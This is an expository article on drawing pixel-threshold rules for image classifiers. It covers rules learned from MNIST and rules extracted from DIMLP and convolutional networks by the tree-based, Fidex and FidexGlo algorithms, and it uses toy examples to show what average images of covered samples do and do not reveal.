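# Visualising Learned Rules over Image Pixels

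## What a rule over pixels is

A pixel rule is an if-then statement about an image whose conditions compare the brightness of single pixels with fixed thresholds. For example, if this pixel is brighter than 100 and that one is no brighter than 30, then the image shows a zero. Some image classifiers (programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed number of classes) consist entirely of such rules. Others, especially neural networks, compute their answers in ways nobody can follow step by step, and researchers describe them with pixel rules afterwards. Rules are known for being readable in fields such as medicine, where the conditions mention things like blood pressure, but they lose most of that readability when the conditions are about pixels. Researchers therefore draw a pixel rule by averaging the training images that satisfy it and marking the tested pixels on the average image.

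### From an image to a list of numbers

Work on visualising rules relies heavily on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test examples (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Each number is a shade of grey from 0 (black) to 255 (white) (Mitra and Baral, 2018, *Incremental and Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Mutually Distinct Examples*). The bright pixels form the strokes of the digit.

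The original scans were pure black and white. Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* attributes the grey levels to smoothing when each digit was resized to fit a 20 × 20 box, so intermediate values sit mostly along the edges of strokes. Each digit was then centred in the 28 × 28 frame, which leaves the outermost rows and columns nearly always 0. Centring also means that pixel 386 falls on roughly the same part of each zero. Without that alignment, a rule about pixel 386 would be of little use.

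The grid becomes a single list, row after row, from x₀ to x₇₈₃. Dividing *k* by 28 gives pixel *k*'s row as the whole part and its column as the remainder, both counted from zero. A classifier is a function from these 784 numbers to one of ten labels. A neural network typically computes a score for each digit through layers of weighted sums and returns the digit with the highest score, while a classifier made of rules compares pixel values with thresholds.

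### One rule, two conditions, five images

*Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2017) defines a rule as a set of conditions and a conclusion. Each condition (many papers call these "antecedents") compares one input xᵢ with a real number t. Over an image, each condition has the form xᵢ > t or xᵢ ≤ t, and all of them must hold at once.

In a toy image of 3 × 3 pixels, numbered 0 to 8, pixel 1 is the middle of the top row and pixel 4 is the centre. An example of a rule over these pixels is "if x₁ > 128 and x₄ ≤ 100, then the class is 'ring'".

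| Image | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | x₁ > 128? | x₄ ≤ 100? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a ring | 200, 220, 210 | 190, 10, 205 | 215, 230, 200 | yes | yes | yes |
| B, a faint ring | 90, 120, 100 | 110, 0, 95 | 100, 130, 90 | no | yes | no |
| C, a vertical bar | 0, 240, 0 | 0, 250, 0 | 0, 235, 0 | yes | no | no |
| D, a bar along the top | 230, 240, 225 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
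| E, a diamond with a grey centre | 0, 129, 0 | 140, 100, 150 | 0, 160, 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The rule covers A, D and E, which means only that those images satisfy every condition. B looks like a ring, but the rule excludes it because its top pixel is slightly too dim. D is not a ring, but both of its tested pixels satisfy the conditions. The tested pixels in E have values exactly at the two limits.

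Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Each condition cuts that space at one value on one axis, so together the conditions leave a region, the rule's box, with sides parallel to the axes. In the toy case, x₁ can take 127 of its 256 values, x₄ can take 101, and the other seven pixels can take any value. About a fifth of all possible 3 × 3 images lie in the box, and nearly all of them look like television static. Similarly, a rule with eight conditions over MNIST leaves 776 pixels free.

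In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) calls rules with such interval conditions "propositional" and distinguishes them from "oblique" rules, whose conditions compare weighted sums of several inputs. An oblique condition involves several pixels, so there is no obvious place to mark it on the image.

### Rule sets, ordered and unordered

One rule seldom describes a whole classifier. A rule set does so with a collection of rules, usually many for each class. Its fidelity is the share of images on which the rule set and the classifier give the same class. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) writes this as Q/P, for Q agreements on P images. The paper presents one algorithm that builds a rule around a single image (Fidex) and another that builds a rule set over a whole training set (FidexGlo). Accuracy measures agreement with the true labels instead, so a rule that reproduces a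 classifier's mistake raises fidelity and lowers accuracy.

Some images satisfy no rule. For these, Bologna and Hayashi use the network's own answer. Many classifiers made only of rules return a default class instead, usually the largest one. Nössig, Hell and Moser (2023), in *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning*, object that no rule justifies such a prediction. They pick the class whose rule comes closest to being satisfied. In their example, an image meets six of the eight conditions of a rule for the digit zero, which counts as a 75% match.

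The rules in a set can be unordered or ordered. In an ordered rule set, also known as a rule list or decision list, an "else" joins each rule to the one before it, and the first rule that covers an image decides its class. Suppose a second rule follows the toy rule: if x₁ > 128 and x₄ ≤ 100, then "ring"; else if x₁ > 128, then "bar". Images A, C, D and E all satisfy the second rule's printed condition, but the first rule already covers A, D and E. The second rule applies only to images that fail the first, so its full condition is x₁ > 128 *and* x₄ > 100, and it covers only C of the five images. Anyone who drew the rule as printed would leave the centre pixel, x₄, unmarked and would average all four images instead of using C alone.

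The toy case is unusually simple because its hidden part reduces to a single extra condition. An eight-condition rule fails when at least one of its conditions fails, and cutting one box out of another generally leaves a shape that is no longer a box. In a list of such rules, the tenth has its own eight conditions plus nine of these exclusions, which contain 72 alternative tests in all. Marks that each mean "this must hold" cannot express these alternatives. Bologna and Hayashi therefore work with unordered rules, where all the conditions are explicit and a reader can examine each rule alone. However, unordered sets generally contain more rules and more conditions than ordered ones.

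Even without "else", rules can depend on one another, because two rules for different classes may cover the same image. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) argue in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that most rule sets described as unordered still impose an implicit order when they resolve such conflicts. In their example, one rule gives a 72% chance of flight delay in winter snow, another gives 35% for evening departures from large hubs, and a snowy December evening departure from a hub satisfies both. If the method ranks the rules and uses the higher-ranked one, the lower one applies only where no higher-ranked rule does, and that condition is not printed with the rule.

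By that standard, the tie-break of Nössig and colleagues, who let the longest satisfied rule win, also imposes an order. FidexGlo keeps only the rules for the class that the classifier returns. This doesn't rank the rules, but a reader needs the classifier to resolve overlaps. Resolving overlaps in these ways is a much smaller problem for drawing than an explicit ordered list, because the picture of an unordered rule still shows correctly which images the rule covers, even if it cannot show whether the rule determines their final class.

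### Rules learned from data and rules extracted from a network

What a drawing of a rule depicts depends on where the rule comes from. A rule learner searches labelled training images for conditions that separate one class from the rest, and the resulting rules are themselves the classifier. Mitra and Baral learned rules this way for MNIST after reducing each image to a 7 × 7 grid of blocks, but the results were poor for most digits. Their program produced 4,606 rules for the digit two and still recognised only 33% of the twos in the test set.

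Nössig, Hell and Moser (2022), in *Rule Learning by Modularity*, used the full 28 × 28 resolution and converted every pixel to black or white. They first sorted the images of each digit into clusters of similar shape (straight, round and slanted zeros, for instance), then learned at most 20 rules per cluster, and reached 94.3% accuracy over all ten digits. In the more recent *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026), a model learns to tell one digit from another, and the rule appears as highlighted areas on the image. If certain areas are all black, the digit is a one, and otherwise it is a zero.

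Neural networks exceed 99% accuracy on MNIST, which is one good reason to train a network first and then extract rules from it. The extraction algorithm searches for rules that reproduce the network's answers, even where those answers are wrong. Bologna and Hayashi extracted theirs from DIMLPs (discretized interpretable multilayer perceptrons), networks whose design fixes the possible decision thresholds on each input at known positions. *Fidex and FidexGlo* extends the approach to convolutional networks, the standard type for images. In both cases the extracted rules are separate from the network and can classify an image differently. Bologna and Hayashi show a handwritten five that their network classified correctly although it matched a rule for eight.

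According to Wurm, a rule holds for a network only if *every* possible input that satisfies the conditions also receives the stated class. Wurm proves that checking this is co-NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to verify, but nobody knows an efficient general method for proving that none exists. Fidex instead measures a rule's agreement with the network on the training images, which are a tiny sample of the points in any box.

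A picture of a learned rule shows a working part of the classifier, so if the picture looks absurd, that part of the classifier is absurd too. An extracted rule is part of a description of the network, so if its picture looks absurd, the fault may lie with either the network or the extraction, and we cannot tell which from the picture alone.

### Why the rules need drawing

Rules of either kind are easy to print, and print serves well when the inputs have names. Nössig and colleagues give a rule for diabetes that tests whether blood pressure lies between 70 and 80 and insulin between 140 and 170. A doctor can argue with that. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) has one for photographs: a room with a bed and a pillow in it, but no sink, is a bedroom. It reads like a sentence because its conditions are already concepts. Pixels have only numbers, and a rule for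 the digit zero looks like this:

```
IF   x215 > 120  AND  x325 <= 30  AND  x382 <= 45  AND  x386 > 95
AND  x443 > 140  AND  x462 <= 25  AND  x466 <= 60  AND  x719 <= 10
THEN digit = 0
```

The pixel numbers and the direction of each test come from a rule that Nössig and colleagues learned from MNIST. Their rule distinguishes only black from white, so the grey thresholds here are invented. They also use "black" for a pixel with ink on it, the opposite of the brightness scale above, which is another reason such rules are easy to misread as text. Eight conditions is an ordinary length. Bologna and Hayashi's rules for telling fives from eights averaged between 7.4 and 7.7 conditions, and the most compact of the three types of network they compared on the full training data still needed about 262 rules, or more than 1,900 printed tests, to separate just two digits.

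A reader can decode the rule by hand. Dividing 386 by 28 gives 13 with remainder 22, so if the count starts at zero, the pixel is about halfway down and well to the right. The same calculation for the others puts the three bright pixels (215, 386 and 443) along the right-hand arc of the zero. Pixels 325, 382, 462 and 466 are in the hole, and 719 is close to the bottom edge, where there should be only background. The rule is sensible, but this is hard to see from its printed form. The pixel numbers are also a poor guide to distance, because the pixel directly below 215 is number 243.

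A picture of a rule should show where the tests fall and whether each pixel must be bright or dark. It should also show how strict each test is, since x₇₁₉ ≤ 10 allows almost no ink while x₄₆₆ ≤ 60 allows the blurred edge of a stroke. Finally, the reader needs to know which images the rule covers, and decoding the conditions cannot show this. Because 776 pixels are free, the rule might cover round zeros or slanted ones, and it might also cover shapes that are not zeros, as the toy rule covered image D.

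Researchers use two basic pictures to visualise a rule over pixels. The average image is the pixel-by-pixel mean of the training images that the rule covers, and it shows what those images have in common. The threshold overlay marks the pixels that the rule tests on an image, in one colour where the rule requires a value above the threshold and in another where it requires a value at most the threshold. Bologna and Hayashi draw the threshold overlay on top of the average image.

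## How threshold rules are obtained from a trained image classifier

To extract rules with pixel thresholds from a network, an algorithm has to find where the network's classification can change. This is hard in an ordinary neural network because its first layer computes weighted sums of many pixels. The boundary between two classes therefore runs at a slant through image space, and conditions on single pixels can only approximate it. Bologna and Hayashi avoid this problem by using a restricted network, the DIMLP, in which every boundary between classes consists of thresholds on single pixels. A short calculation gives the position of each threshold.

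### One neuron per pixel

The first layer of a DIMLP has one neuron for each pixel, connected only to that pixel. The neuron multiplies the pixel's value x by a weight w, adds a constant b (the bias), and passes the result through a staircase function, which is flat except where it jumps. The layers above are those of an ordinary network and can combine the pixels freely.

The simplest staircase has a single step, as in an example from *Fidex* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2024) with w = 1 and b = −2. The neuron outputs 0 when x is at most 2 and 1 when x is greater, because w·x + b crosses zero at −b/w = 2. The next neuron multiplies this output by 10 and subtracts 5, which gives −5 at or below the threshold and 5 above it. If the sign decides the class, the class changes only at x = 2. With a multiplier of 0 instead of 10, the result would be −5 on both sides, so the threshold would not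 affect the class.

The first layer fixes where boundaries can lie, and the later layers determine which of them exist. Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, call the possible boundaries "virtual" and use the extraction algorithm to find which ones are effective. A boundary may be effective in only part of image space. For example, the brightness of one pixel may matter only when another pixel is dark, so a rule usually needs several conditions.

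The first networks of this kind used the single step. According to Bologna (2021), in *A Rule Extraction Technique Applied to Ensembles of Neural Networks*, training them required simulated annealing, a slow random search, and the DIMLP later replaced the step with a staircase that approximates the sigmoid. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is the smooth S-shaped curve that many networks use anyway. With Θ steps between a lower limit a_min and an upper limit a_max, the staircase is

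```
S(x) = σ( a_min + floor( Θ · (x − a_min) / (a_max − a_min) ) · (a_max − a_min) / Θ )
```

where "floor" means rounding down. Below a_min and above a_max the function stays constant. The defaults are −5, 5 and 50 steps.

A staircase is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the usual training method, which adjusts each weight according to the slope of the error, cannot work with it. Bologna and Hayashi compute the slopes with the smooth sigmoid instead and use the staircase only to calculate the error that determines when to stop training. With enough steps, the staircase and the sigmoid give nearly the same error. For their deep networks, they first train the layers one after another as autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their own input), keeping the wiring of one neuron per pixel in the first autoencoder. They then retrain the whole network on the digit labels.

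Two images produce exactly the same output if no threshold separates their values at any pixel. The thresholds therefore divide image space into a finite number of cells, each with one class. With 50 thresholds on each of 784 pixels, there are 51⁷⁸⁴ cells, which is too many to list. So even when all the thresholds are known, they still have to be combined into rules.

### Where the thresholds lie

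The staircase jumps whenever w·x + b reaches the edge of a stair, and the edges lie at equal distances between a_min and a_max. Solving for x gives the position of threshold k on a pixel:

```
t_k = (1/w) · ( (a_min − b) + (k/Θ) · (a_max − a_min) ),    k = 0, 1, ..., Θ
```

The staircase has the same height on both sides of the first of these Θ + 1 values, so at most Θ of them can be boundaries.

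In a DIMLP the weight and bias can come from training. Other versions of the method fix them beforehand at w = 1/γ and b = −μ/γ, where μ is the pixel's mean over the training images and γ is its standard deviation (μ has a second meaning in Fidex, below). With these values, w·x + b is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel lies above its mean, and with the default range the formula reduces to t_k = μ + γ·(−5 + 10k/Θ).

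As an example, take a pixel near the middle of the image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.3. With 50 steps, the thresholds run from −1.1 to 1.9 and lie 0.3 × 10/50 = 0.06 apart. Most fall outside the range of pixel values and are useless. The 17 usable thresholds, k = 19 to k = 35, are 0.04, 0.10, 0.16 and so on up to 1.00. On the scale from 0 to 255, they are about 15 grey levels apart. For a condition like x ≤ 0.34 (grey level 87), the nearest other possible limits are therefore grey levels 71 and 102. With 255 steps, the spacing would shrink to three grey levels and about 85 thresholds would be usable.

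The thresholds are very different for a pixel near the border of the frame. Suppose the pixel is black in nearly every image, with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its thresholds lie 0.002 apart, or half a grey level, and the highest is 0.051, or grey level 13. Many of the 26 thresholds above zero are redundant, since two thresholds between the same pair of grey levels separate the same images. More importantly, no threshold lies between grey level 14 and pure white, so the network treats a faint smudge on this pixel exactly as it treats a thick stroke. Any condition on the pixel can only distinguish "no ink" from "a trace of ink". A reader who sees such a pixel marked "must be above the threshold" might imagine a bright pixel, when grey level 5 could be enough.

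If a pixel has the same value in every training image, its standard deviation is zero and the formula does not work. This does not matter in practice, because no threshold on that pixel could separate any of the training images from the others.

### The 2017 algorithm: build a tree, then cut it back

With 50 steps per pixel, a 784-pixel digit image has 784 × 50 = 39,200 candidate thresholds. The algorithm that Bologna and Hayashi used in 2017 first ranks them by relevance, which is the number of training images for which a threshold marks a transition to a different class, as predicted by the network.

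The algorithm then builds a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. At each branching point, it tests the threshold with the highest relevance in the region of image space that the branch has reached. It labels the end of each branch with the class the network predicts, even if the true label is different. The tests from the root of the tree to the end of a branch form one rule. At this stage, every training image satisfies exactly one rule, and the rules agree with the network on all training images, but there are far too many rules, with too many conditions.

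The rest of the algorithm simplifies the rules without losing that agreement. It removes conditions one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lets the rule cover the most additional training images without changing any classification. It then discards rules that have become unnecessary. Finally, it loosens the remaining conditions by moving each threshold to the value in that pixel's list that lets the rule cover the most additional training images, again without changing any classification.

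In a small invented case, seven training images have three pixels each, and the thresholds are those from the example above (0.04, 0.10, 0.16, ..., 1.00).

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Network's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | ring |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.60 | ring |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 | ring |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.72 | ring |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.90 | ring |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | bar |
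| 7 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.74 | bar |

Suppose the tree produces the rule "if x₁ > 0.52 and x₂ ≤ 0.22 and x₃ > 0.40, then ring", which covers images 1 and 2. Without the first condition, the rule would also cover image 7, a bar, and without the second, it would also cover image 6, the other bar. The third condition can be removed because doing so only adds image 3, which is a ring. The first two conditions are still needed after that.

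The next step is to loosen the rule's limits. Lowering the limit on x₁ from 0.52 to 0.40 makes the rule cover image 5, and raising the limit on x₂ from 0.22 to 0.34 makes it cover image 4. The rule is now "if x₁ > 0.40 and x₂ ≤ 0.34, then ring", and it covers all five rings and neither bar.

These two operations determine what a later drawing of the rule looks like. Pruning determines which pixels get a mark. Here x₃ gets none, although the tree tested it, because the test wasn't needed to match the network's outputs on the training images. This doesn't show that the network ignores x₃. The problem is worse in real images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together. If tests on two neighbours exclude the same images, the algorithm can remove either test but not both, and the mark goes on whichever pixel it happened to keep.

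Loosening sets how strict each condition is, and the data often don't determine that either. In the example, any limit on x₂ from 0.34 to 0.70 covers the same five rings, and so does any limit on x₁ from 0.16 to 0.40. These choices all tie under the stated criterion of covering the most images. A final limit of 0.34 is one of seven positions that cover the same training images, so it doesn't show the exact brightness at which the network changes its answer, even though a threshold does exist there.

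### Fidex: one rule for one image

The 2017 algorithm has to consider the whole training set and all of the thresholds before it can produce any rule, whereas Fidex builds a rule around a single image. As Bologna and colleagues describe it, the rule starts with no conditions, so it covers every image. At each step, Fidex tries every threshold on every pixel and adds the condition that raises the rule's fidelity the most. It stops when the fidelity reaches a target or when it runs out of steps. The rule has to cover the starting image, so if that image is brighter than the threshold at a given pixel, the condition is "above".

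In the documentation of the published software, HES-XPLAIN's *Fidex*, a rule's fidelity depends only on the training images that the rule covers. It is 1 if the network gives the rule's class to all of them.

For image 1 in the table, Fidex starts with a fidelity of 5/7, since five of the seven images are rings. The condition x₁ > 0.88 would raise it to 100% immediately, but only because it covers no image except image 1. Fidex prevents such rules by requiring a minimum coverage, two images by default. Of the conditions that meet this minimum, only x₃ > 0.76 reaches 100%, and it covers images 1 and 5. The finished rule is therefore "if x₃ > 0.76, then ring", which tests only the pixel that the 2017 algorithm had pruned.

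For image 3, Fidex produces "if x₃ ≤ 0.64, then ring", which covers images 2 and 3. One rule requires the pixel to be bright and the other requires it not to be, yet both are for the same class and have perfect fidelity. Using 60,000 digits instead of seven images would rule out most accidents of this kind. But the example shows that Fidex searches for one set of conditions that isolates images of one class, and there may be many such sets with different pixels. It also does not loosen the thresholds afterwards.

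Fidex is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single step each time and never goes back. It can therefore miss two conditions that raise fidelity only when used together. If it fails to reach its target, Bologna and colleagues suggest running it again, with the same settings or different ones, because it is partly random and may succeed the second time. The software can also search for a rule with smaller coverage, allows 30 failed attempts by default, and can accept a fidelity as low as 0.75 when it has to produce a rule. The two bars in the table would need one of these fallbacks, because any box that contains both also contains image 4.

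### Parameters and random dropout

Five parameters control the search. *Fidex and FidexGlo* reports their values for its three image problems: handwritten digits, happy and unhappy faces, and photographs of walls with and without cracks.

| Parameter | Meaning | Default | Digits | Faces | Cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | fewest training images a rule may cover | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ρ | largest number of steps | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
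| φ | fidelity to reach | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| p | share of pixels ignored at each step | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| q | share of thresholds ignored at each step | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Since each step adds at most one condition, ρ also limits the number of marks in a drawing. The software documentation recommends ρ = 25 for images.

The last two parameters, the dropout rates, save time. A 64 × 64 image with 255 steps has 4,096 × 255 = 1,044,480 candidate thresholds, and without dropout Fidex would try all of them at every iteration. With both rates at 0.95, it randomly draws 5% of the pixels and 5% of the thresholds on each, so it tries about 2,600. For the digits, both rates are 0.8, which leaves 4% of the candidates.

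Because of this randomness, a second run with a different seed can mark different pixels in the drawing for the same image and network. Each marked pixel was the best of those sampled, and the best pixel overall was probably not among them. Fidex is deterministic without dropout if the pixels are always in the same order.

It is uncertain how much the dropout harms the rules. *Fidex and FidexGlo* tests this on a table of radar measurements with 34 inputs, where the rules changed little up to dropout rates of 0.7 or 0.8. Beyond that, rules from ensembles of DIMLPs needed more conditions to make up for the missing inputs. All three image experiments used rates at or above that limit. Images are much more redundant than 34 radar readings, so a missing pixel usually has a good substitute nearby, but the paper includes no equivalent test on images.

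### FidexGlo: from single rules to a rule set

FidexGlo runs Fidex once for every training image, ranks the resulting rules by the number of training images they cover, and takes rules from the top of the ranking until every training image has one. In the toy case, no single condition isolates image 4 with another ring, so Fidex needs two conditions and could produce "if x₁ > 0.16 and x₂ ≤ 0.34, then ring". This rule covers all five rings, so it would go to the top of the ranking, and the narrow rules for images 1 and 3 would cover no additional images. The ranking favours rules that are already wide, which partly replaces the pruning and loosening that the 2017 algorithm uses to widen its rules.

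HES-XPLAIN's *FidexGloRules* documentation describes three versions of this step, from the slowest, which produces the best rules, to the fastest, which produces decent ones. The ranking guarantees a rule only for each training image, so a new image may fall outside every rule. In that case, HES-XPLAIN can optionally run Fidex on the image to generate a new rule.

FidexGlo tends to give more rules than the older algorithm, with fewer conditions in each. On a table of spam e-mails, using the same type of network, Bologna and colleagues obtained an average of 289 rules with 2.5 conditions per rule from FidexGlo, and 90 rules with 5.5 conditions per rule from the older algorithm. If the same holds for images, a reader will have more pictures to look at, with fewer marks on each.

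Fidex and FidexGlo replaced an older algorithm mainly to reduce running time. Let d be the number of pixels, Θ the number of steps in the staircase and s the number of training images. Fidex makes at most ρ passes through dΘ thresholds, and for each threshold it checks which of the s images the rule would cover. Its running time is therefore O(ρdΘs), meaning that it grows at worst in proportion to ρdΘs. FidexGlo repeats this for each of the s images, so its running time is O(ρdΘs²). The older algorithm's running time is O(d⁴Θ⁴s²).

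Doubling the width and height of an image makes d four times as large, which multiplies the worst-case running time of FidexGlo by 4 and that of the older algorithm, which grows with the fourth power of d, by 256. These factors are calculated, not measured. The older algorithm did run on MNIST, but Bologna and Hayashi had to shrink the digits to 11 × 11 pixels for some of their experiments to keep the running time down.

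FidexGlo still needs a lot of computation because the number of checks grows with s², the square of the number of training images. With 784 pixels, 50 steps in the staircase, 60,000 images and ρ = 20, a single rule can take 47 billion checks. A full rule set would take 60,000 times as many, but dropout removes most of them. *Fidex and FidexGlo* gives an example in which one rule set took 13 hours on 128 processors. The work is easy to run in parallel because the rule for one image does not depend on the rule for another.

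### Convolutional networks in two steps

Everything so far relies on a first layer with one neuron per pixel. The first layer of a convolutional network instead consists of filters, each of which slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of a small patch. If the patch is 5 × 5 pixels, even the first layer's boundaries involve 25 pixels at once, and later layers combine these sums further. Bologna and his co-authors have found two ways to obtain threshold rules from such networks.

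In *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, Bologna and Fossati (2020) divide a trained network in two. The lower part contains the convolutional layers and turns an image into filter responses. The upper part is an ordinary network that turns those responses into a class. In their network for MNIST, the upper part has 512 inputs, 256 hidden neurons and ten outputs.

They begin with the upper part of the network, inserting a staircase layer between the filter responses and the first ordinary layer. The staircase layer approximates the identity function by rounding each value down to the nearest step. The weights above it are unchanged. The resulting network, which they call a VDIMLP (virtual DIMLP), gives nearly the same answers as the original, classifying 99.31% of the test digits correctly with 50 steps and 99.36% with 100, compared with 99.39% for the unmodified network. Since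 each filter response now has its own staircase, the tree-based algorithm can extract rules from the network. A condition in such a rule might be "filter response 212 is above 0.6", which still means little to a person and does not correspond to any one pixel.

The second step translates each of these rules into rules over pixels. Bologna and Fossati treat each rule as a yes-or-no problem, where the training images that satisfy the rule are the positive class and all others are the negative class. They then build a second network, the DICON (discretized interpretable convolutional network), which has a staircase layer directly on the pixels, followed by the original convolutional layers. Two small layers on top encode the rule. Each neuron in the first checks one condition on a filter response, and a single neuron in the second outputs 1 only if all the checks succeed. The extraction algorithm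 then looks for pixel rules that reproduce this output.

The most frequently satisfied of the upper rules covers 2,479 training images, all showing similar 1s, and Bologna and Fossati needed 157 pixel rules to describe it. They picked three other rules at random, which needed 124, 204 and 218 pixel rules. The upper part alone had more than 1,500 rules, so at that rate a complete description in pixels would take a few hundred thousand.

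The translation works only if the upper rules are unordered, because a DICON encodes just the conditions stated in a rule. Unordered rules can also be translated independently of each other, and therefore in parallel.

Even so, the second step was too slow for large networks. The extraction program ran on ordinary processors, not graphics chips. For skin lesions, Bologna and Fossati reduced colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels to grey images of 28 × 28. They also tried VGG, a 16-layer network already trained on a large collection of photographs, but stopped after the first step and so obtained no pixel rules from it.

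### A frozen staircase at the input

*Fidex and FidexGlo* takes a much simpler approach, placing one layer between the image and the first convolutional layer, with one neuron for each pixel. Each neuron normalises its pixel using the fixed weight 1/γ and bias −μ/γ from the formula above, then applies a staircase function. This layer is frozen during training, while the convolutional layers above it learn as usual.

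The filters above the step functions still add up 25 pixels at a time, but each pixel now enters the sum as a step function of its value. As long as no pixel crosses one of its thresholds, the filters' inputs stay the same, so the network's output can't change either. This holds for any number of layers of any kind. The thresholds can be calculated from the mean and standard deviation of each pixel, without inspecting the trained weights.

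Fidex suits such a network because it needs only the list of thresholds and the network's output for each training image. The network's depth affects how long it takes to compute these outputs, which is done once per image, but not the search that follows. VGG, which had been impractical in 2020, was one of the two network types used in the digit experiments and the only one used for faces and cracks.

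The two approaches explain slightly different things. Bologna and Fossati extract rules from a close approximation of a finished network, so some errors can enter before the extraction starts. The frozen layer avoids this approximation because the network that classifies the images already contains the staircase. However, the layer has to be in place before training, and a network already in use, say in a hospital, doesn't have one. Adding the layer and retraining, as the paper does with VGG's pretrained weights, produces a new network, and rules extracted from it don't describe the original.

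Because of the frozen layer, each rule condition also applies to a single pixel, even when the network above that layer detects edges and textures. Boutay and Bologna (2025) instead extract rules from a second model that gives each patch of the image a probability.

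## The average image of the samples a rule covers

If a rule covers n training images, each pixel j of its average image has the mean brightness of that pixel over those n images:

```
a_j = ( x_j(1) + x_j(2) + ... + x_j(n) ) / n
```

where x_j(m) is the value of pixel j in the m-th covered image. Bologna and Hayashi define it in the same way, with row and column indices, and call the result the rule's centroid. The rule selects the images, and after that the calculation uses neither the rule's thresholds nor the network.

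The toy rule "if x₁ > 128 and x₄ ≤ 100, then the class is 'ring'" covered a ring (A), a bar along the top (D) and a diamond (E). Adding a second ring, F, gives four covered images to average.

| Image | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a ring | 200, 220, 210 | 190, 10, 205 | 215, 230, 200 |
| D, a bar along the top | 230, 240, 225 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| E, a diamond with a grey centre | 0, 129, 0 | 140, 100, 150 | 0, 160, 0 |
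| F, another ring | 210, 211, 205 | 210, 10, 205 | 205, 210, 200 |
| Sum | 640, 800, 640 | 540, 120, 560 | 420, 600, 400 |
| Average | 160, 200, 160 | 135, 30, 140 | 105, 150, 100 |

The average is a ring that is somewhat brighter at the top. You can't tell from it that one of the four images is a bar. The bottom right pixel is 100, a mid-grey that none of the four images has there, since two have 200 and two have 0.

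Bologna and Hayashi drew average images for rules that tell fives from eights. One of their ensembles (groups of networks whose answers are combined) gave 431 rules, and they print the average images of the 16 that cover the most training images. The widest rule covers 1,705 of the 11,272 training images. Many of the 16 average images look alike because the rules overlap, so the same digit enters several averages. For ensembles of this type, they report about 262 rules on average, each covering about 195 images, so a typical training digit contributes to four or five average images.

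### A rule for the digit one

*Fidex and FidexGlo* includes a rule for the digit one that covers 1,426 training images and 242 test images, and it classifies all the test images correctly. The average of the images it covers leans to the right, which the paper describes as the tendency of the rule. The paper shows three of the covered test images beside the average, and one is clearly straighter.

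The average image shows the middle of a range of slants but not the width of the range. If all 1,426 ones leaned by 15 degrees, the average would lean by 15 degrees. If their slants were spread evenly between 0 and 30 degrees, the average would lean by about the same amount, and the only visible difference would be more blur towards the ends of the stroke. The lean may also be unrelated to the rule. Many people slant their ones to the right, so the average of all the ones in MNIST may lean just as much.

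The paper calls the average image a prototype and describes it as a higher-level explanation than the pixel conditions. In reply to a reviewer of *Fidex and FidexGlo*, Bologna and his co-authors wrote that the average images make the rules understandable, but that they do not know exactly how experts in a field perceive such rules. "Prototype" is slightly misleading because it suggests a typical member of the group, and the average is usually not a member.

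### What averaging preserves

The average image always satisfies the rule. Each condition concerns only one pixel, so we can check them separately. If a condition is x_i > t, every covered image has a value above t at pixel i, so their mean there is also above t. The same argument works for x_i ≤ t. In the toy case, the average image has x₁ = 200, which is above 128, and x₄ = 30, which is below 100.

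The rule's box is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the box stays inside it. The mean of any number of points in a convex region also lies in that region.

In an ordered rule list, the average of the images a rule covers is no longer guaranteed to fall under that rule. For example, the second rule in the list "if x₁ > 100 and x₂ > 100, then A; else if x₁ > 50, then B" covers an image with x₁ = 200 and x₂ = 0 and another with x₁ = 60 and x₂ = 250. Their average has x₁ = 130 and x₂ = 125, so it falls under the first rule. Using this average to visualise the second rule would therefore show an image that the list assigns to class A.

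Even with unordered rules, the average image is guaranteed only to satisfy the rule, and the network may give it a different class. Fidex checks that the network gives the rule's class to the covered training images, but the average is a new image. Suppose a network classifies an image as "slanted" when exactly one of two corner pixels is brighter than 100. Two images, each with a different corner at 255 and the other at 0, are both "slanted". In their average, both corners are 127.5, so the network classifies the average differently.

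Real networks have class regions that are not convex either. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined straight lines in image space between pairs of correctly classified test photographs of ships. The network's classification stayed "ship" along 89% of the lines and changed somewhere along the other 11%. The average of two images is the midpoint of the line between them, and a line that leaves the class may still have its midpoint inside it, so the average of two ships is probably misclassified less than 11% of the time. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) gives evidence for the weaker property that some continuous path within a class joins any two of its images. That path may be curved, so it need not pass through their average.

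In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) fed a million images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, averaged the images it assigned to each digit, and gave the ten averages back to the network. It classified nine of them as the expected digit, but it classified the average of the "8" images as a 2.

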